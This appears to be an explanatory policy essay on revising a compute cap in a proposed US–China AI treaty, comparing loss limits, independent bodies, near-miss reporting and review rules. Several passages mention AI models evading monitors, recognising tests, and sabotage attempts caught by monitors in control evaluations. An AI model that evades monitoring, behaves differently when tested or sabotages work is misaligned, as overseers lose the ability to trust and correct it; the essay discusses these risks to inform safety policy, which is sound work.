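A limit on loss does not become looser as training methods improve, while a fixed limit on compute does, because developers need less compute to reach the same loss. But a developer knows how much compute a run will use before starting it, and can only forecast the loss. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the loss during training and stop the run before it passes the limit.

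In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss leaves out the progress models make in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

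Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He adds that companies limited only on the main run would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. MIRI's draft addresses some of these problems by limiting reinforcement learning as well as the main run, and by restricting research.

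Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes each piece easier to predict. A simple comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this would be easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Companies that wanted to continue could argue that almost any new tool was a successor. Pachocki also expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, so a tool that met the condition when governments wrote it might not be good enough later.

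Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those measures are closer to the danger people fear, and governments could quantify them.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects, much as Matthew Barnett did, that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. Governments that could not meet strict conditions would be tempted to rewrite them. Anthropic abandoned its own commitment to pause in less than three years. Conditions in a treaty would be harder to rewrite than Anthropic's commitment, because both governments would have to agree and anyone could compare the new conditions with the old ones.

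### An independent body

Economists have studied a similar temptation in monetary policy. A government can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect, but people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff showed that society could do better by giving the decision to a central banker who disliked inflation more than the public did. He also found that this banker should not care only about inflation, because such a banker would do too little when a shock hit the economy.

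Suppose a higher cap would be worth a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe if the harm were weighed properly. Leaders who expect to be out of office by the time anything goes wrong might count only a quarter of the harm and accept a risk of up to 0.4 percent. An official who counted the harm double would accept no more than 0.05 percent. Letting that official decide instead of the leaders would prevent the bad increases, with risks between 0.1 and 0.4 percent, but also the good ones with risks between 0.05 and 0.1 percent. An official who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would never approve any increase.

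The public can judge a central bank because it publishes its target and inflation figures are public. After ten quiet years under a compute cap, nobody could tell whether the responsible official had been wise or needlessly strict. An independent body would therefore have to publish its reasoning and forecasts, so that outsiders could at least check the forecasts about permitted models.

The technical body in MIRI's draft would not be independent in this sense. The Executive Council appoints the body's head for four years, can renew the appointment once, can recall him or her at any time and controls the budget. A head who wanted a second term would need to please both the US and Chinese governments. By contrast, members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term.

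Independence does not remove every political problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators created an extra capital requirement for banks called the countercyclical buffer. Central banks or other authorities can raise it when lending grows too fast, then release it in a crisis so that banks can keep lending. Officials worried about "inaction bias", a reluctance to raise the buffer, because doing so has immediate costs during a boom that most people are enjoying, and the benefits come later, if at all.

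Regulators responded by publishing a guide that compares a country's total lending, as a share of its economy, with the long-run trend. The buffer starts when lending is 2 percentage points above the trend and rises evenly to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points above it, so a gap of 6 points implies a buffer of 1.25 percent. Officials can depart from the guide, but European authorities have to publish it every quarter and justify the rate they choose.

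The guide did not eliminate the bias. The United States and many European countries still had a buffer of zero when the pandemic began in 2020, although the guide did not always call for a higher one. The Bank of England went further and decided that the buffer should be above zero even in normal times, at first about 1 percent and later 2 percent, so that its officials could act without first announcing that a dangerous boom was under way.

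Each year, the technical body could publish the compute cap, in FLOP, that would hold capability constant. Governments might still choose a higher cap, but they would have to explain why, and loosening caused by better training methods would then get some of the attention that a formal increase does.

Lifland and colleagues would go further and limit the risk itself. Several outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees would estimate the chance that the company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over a given period, and the government would set a ceiling for the weighted average of their estimates. Their illustrative ceiling is about 1 percent per company per month. They admit that this is enormously high compared with aviation, where American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

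Unlike a fixed cap, a ceiling on risk would let companies advance when they had made it safe to do so. But Lifland and colleagues warn that AI companies would press risk assessors to call their models safe, and that it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. The assessors would also have no record of catastrophes to check their estimates against.

### Making avoided harm visible

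Independent officials could resist pressure more easily if they could show people what a cap was preventing. Atmospheric scientists did this for the ozone layer in 2009, when Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published a simulation of the "world avoided", in which governments never regulated CFCs and production grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. In the simulation, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer by 2060. In the real world, ozone outside the polar regions was only about 2 percent below its earlier level by 2020.

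The simulation is credible because chemists had measured the relevant reactions in laboratories, and the scientists could compare their model with decades of real ozone loss. A similar simulation for AI could estimate how much compute developers would have used without a cap, and perhaps how well their models would have predicted text. It could not show whether those models would have caused a catastrophe, because no one has observed the process it would need to simulate.

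Near misses provide more direct evidence if people report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA staff remove their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. People trust NASA with their mistakes partly because it does not regulate aviation. The system has received more than two million reports.

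AI companies and their staff could make similar reports about permitted models, for example when a model tried to evade its monitors and an engineer happened to notice. Scher and colleagues propose protecting people who report violations or activities that could lead to human extinction, but many near misses would fall into neither category. Inspectors would learn from confidential reports which problems occur at the permitted level and whether several companies were having the same ones. The reports could not show how common the problems were, because reporting is voluntary, or how a model above the cap would behave.

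Supervised experiments could come closest to testing the danger itself. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can test any model trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. For instance, it could have developers train models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP by the same method, then measure how well each helps a novice with dangerous biology or carries out AI research unaided. A steep rise in these abilities with compute would be visible evidence for the cap, and no rise would be evidence against it.

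The results would still cover only models below the cap, so officials would have to extrapolate to a larger model that nobody had trained. An ability might appear suddenly above the cap, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. The forecast would be most reliable for small increases, so governments have a reason to raise a cap in small steps and test the models after each step before taking the next.

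### Institutional sceptics

Officials could also fail to notice that a cap is unnecessary if everyone who interprets the tests and reports believes in the danger. Quiggin saw this problem in the preparations for Y2K, when people who doubted the need for the work had little to gain from saying so.

Quiggin proposes giving someone the job of being sceptical. He cites the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood, and defence lawyers, who argue for people everyone else thinks guilty. Pope John Paul II largely removed the devil's advocate in 1983 and then proclaimed more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined, which Quiggin takes as a sign that the office had been a real obstacle. He also wants a proper evaluation after every large preventive programme. He doubts that either reform would have prevented the overspending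 on Y2K, but thinks they might have reduced it.

The countries in an AI agreement could pay a small office to make the best case that the cap was unnecessary or too low. Its staff would need access to the inspectors' records and the right to propose experiments, and the technical body would have to answer their arguments in public. The staff might find that dangerous abilities had stopped growing with scale, or that new safety methods worked on every permitted model.

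An office assigned to argue against the cap would be most useful after an AI accident had made officials afraid to question it. If governments had adopted the cap purely as a precaution, companies with money at stake would supply plenty of sceptics. The debate would then lack the people the cap might be protecting, and a second office could argue for them. Having both offices would at least make officials hear both arguments, and officials could record each office's predictions about permitted models to learn over time which was more often right.

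### A request to raise the cap tenfold

Suppose an agreement like MIRI's takes effect in 2027 with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the first review conference meets in 2030 after three quiet years. American companies ask for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the American government supports them. The Chinese government opposes the increase because it expects American companies to gain more from it.

The companies' best argument for raising the cap to 10^25 FLOP is that the world has already lived with models trained on that much compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. Raising the cap might therefore only let companies rebuild what people were already using in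 2026.

The risk of allowing a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2030 depends on how much training methods have improved since 2027. If they had been improving threefold a year and the treaty's research restrictions halved the pace, three years would bring a gain of 3^1.5, or about fivefold. The run would then be equivalent to one of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027. If the earlier pace was tenfold a year, the gain would be about 32-fold, and the same run would be equivalent to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models used. Such a run could therefore fall inside the range already tried or well outside it, where each further step is riskier. The technical body would first have to measure how much compute the methods of 2030 need to match a model from 2027.

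A rule for revising a cap would also need to test for the danger. Suppose that permitted models of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP complete 2, 6 and 18 percent of a set of difficult AI research tasks. The score triples with each tenfold increase in compute, so the forecast for 10^25 is 54 percent. Suppose also that in 2027 the governments agreed to allow no model above 30 percent until monitors could catch 99 percent of planted sabotage attempts, and that in 2030 the monitors catch 95 percent. In that case, the companies should not get their tenfold increase. The trend reaches 30 percent at about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so even a threefold increase would be slightly too much.

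If instead the three models scored 2, 3 and 3 percent, the monitors caught 99.5 percent of the attempts and methods had improved only a little, an increase would be reasonable. The table shows what each rule would probably decide if the two governments held to their positions in both cases. The row for twelve governments uses the invented odds from the earlier example.

| Rule | Worrying evidence | Reassuring evidence |
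|---|---|---|
| Both governments must approve any change | Cap stays at 10^24 | Cap stays at 10^24 |
| Cap falls to a third each year unless both vote to hold it | Cap is 3.7 × 10^22 | Cap is 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Cap expires unless both renew it | Cap ends unless one side gives way | Cap ends unless one side gives way |
| Nine of twelve governments must approve an increase | 23% chance of 10^25 | 97% chance of 10^25 |
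| Conditions agreed in advance | Increase refused | Cap rises to 10^25 |
| Independent body decides | Increase probably refused | Cap probably rises in steps |

Under the first three rules, the evidence doesn't affect the outcome, which depends only on what happens when the two governments disagree. MIRI's rule prevents both the dangerous increase and the harmless one, and in the worrying case it leaves the cap at 10^24 when better methods warrant a cut. An expiry date gives the most power to the American government, which can threaten to let the cap end unless China accepts a higher one.

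The conditions agreed in advance do best, partly because the example makes them easy to apply. Real test scores would be noisier, and companies would have had three years to learn how to influence them. Governments could reduce this risk by combining the rules, so that the cap would fall automatically as measured methods improved but rise only if an independent body certified that the conditions had been met. Either government could demand a second assessment but not block the increase indefinitely. The certifying body would become the main target of lobbying, so it would need secure funding and members with long terms.

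No rule for revising the cap can keep a government in the agreement if it wants to leave. Under MIRI's draft, a withdrawing country must give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could still use force against it if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its data centres over a lost argument about the cap. The drafters acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, noting that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

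A government is more likely to stay in the agreement if it expects to win reviews when the evidence supports its position. If the American companies lost the 2030 review because of the worrying test results, their government could wait for better monitors and apply again. But if China vetoed their request despite reassuring results, supporters of withdrawal in Washington would have a much stronger case.
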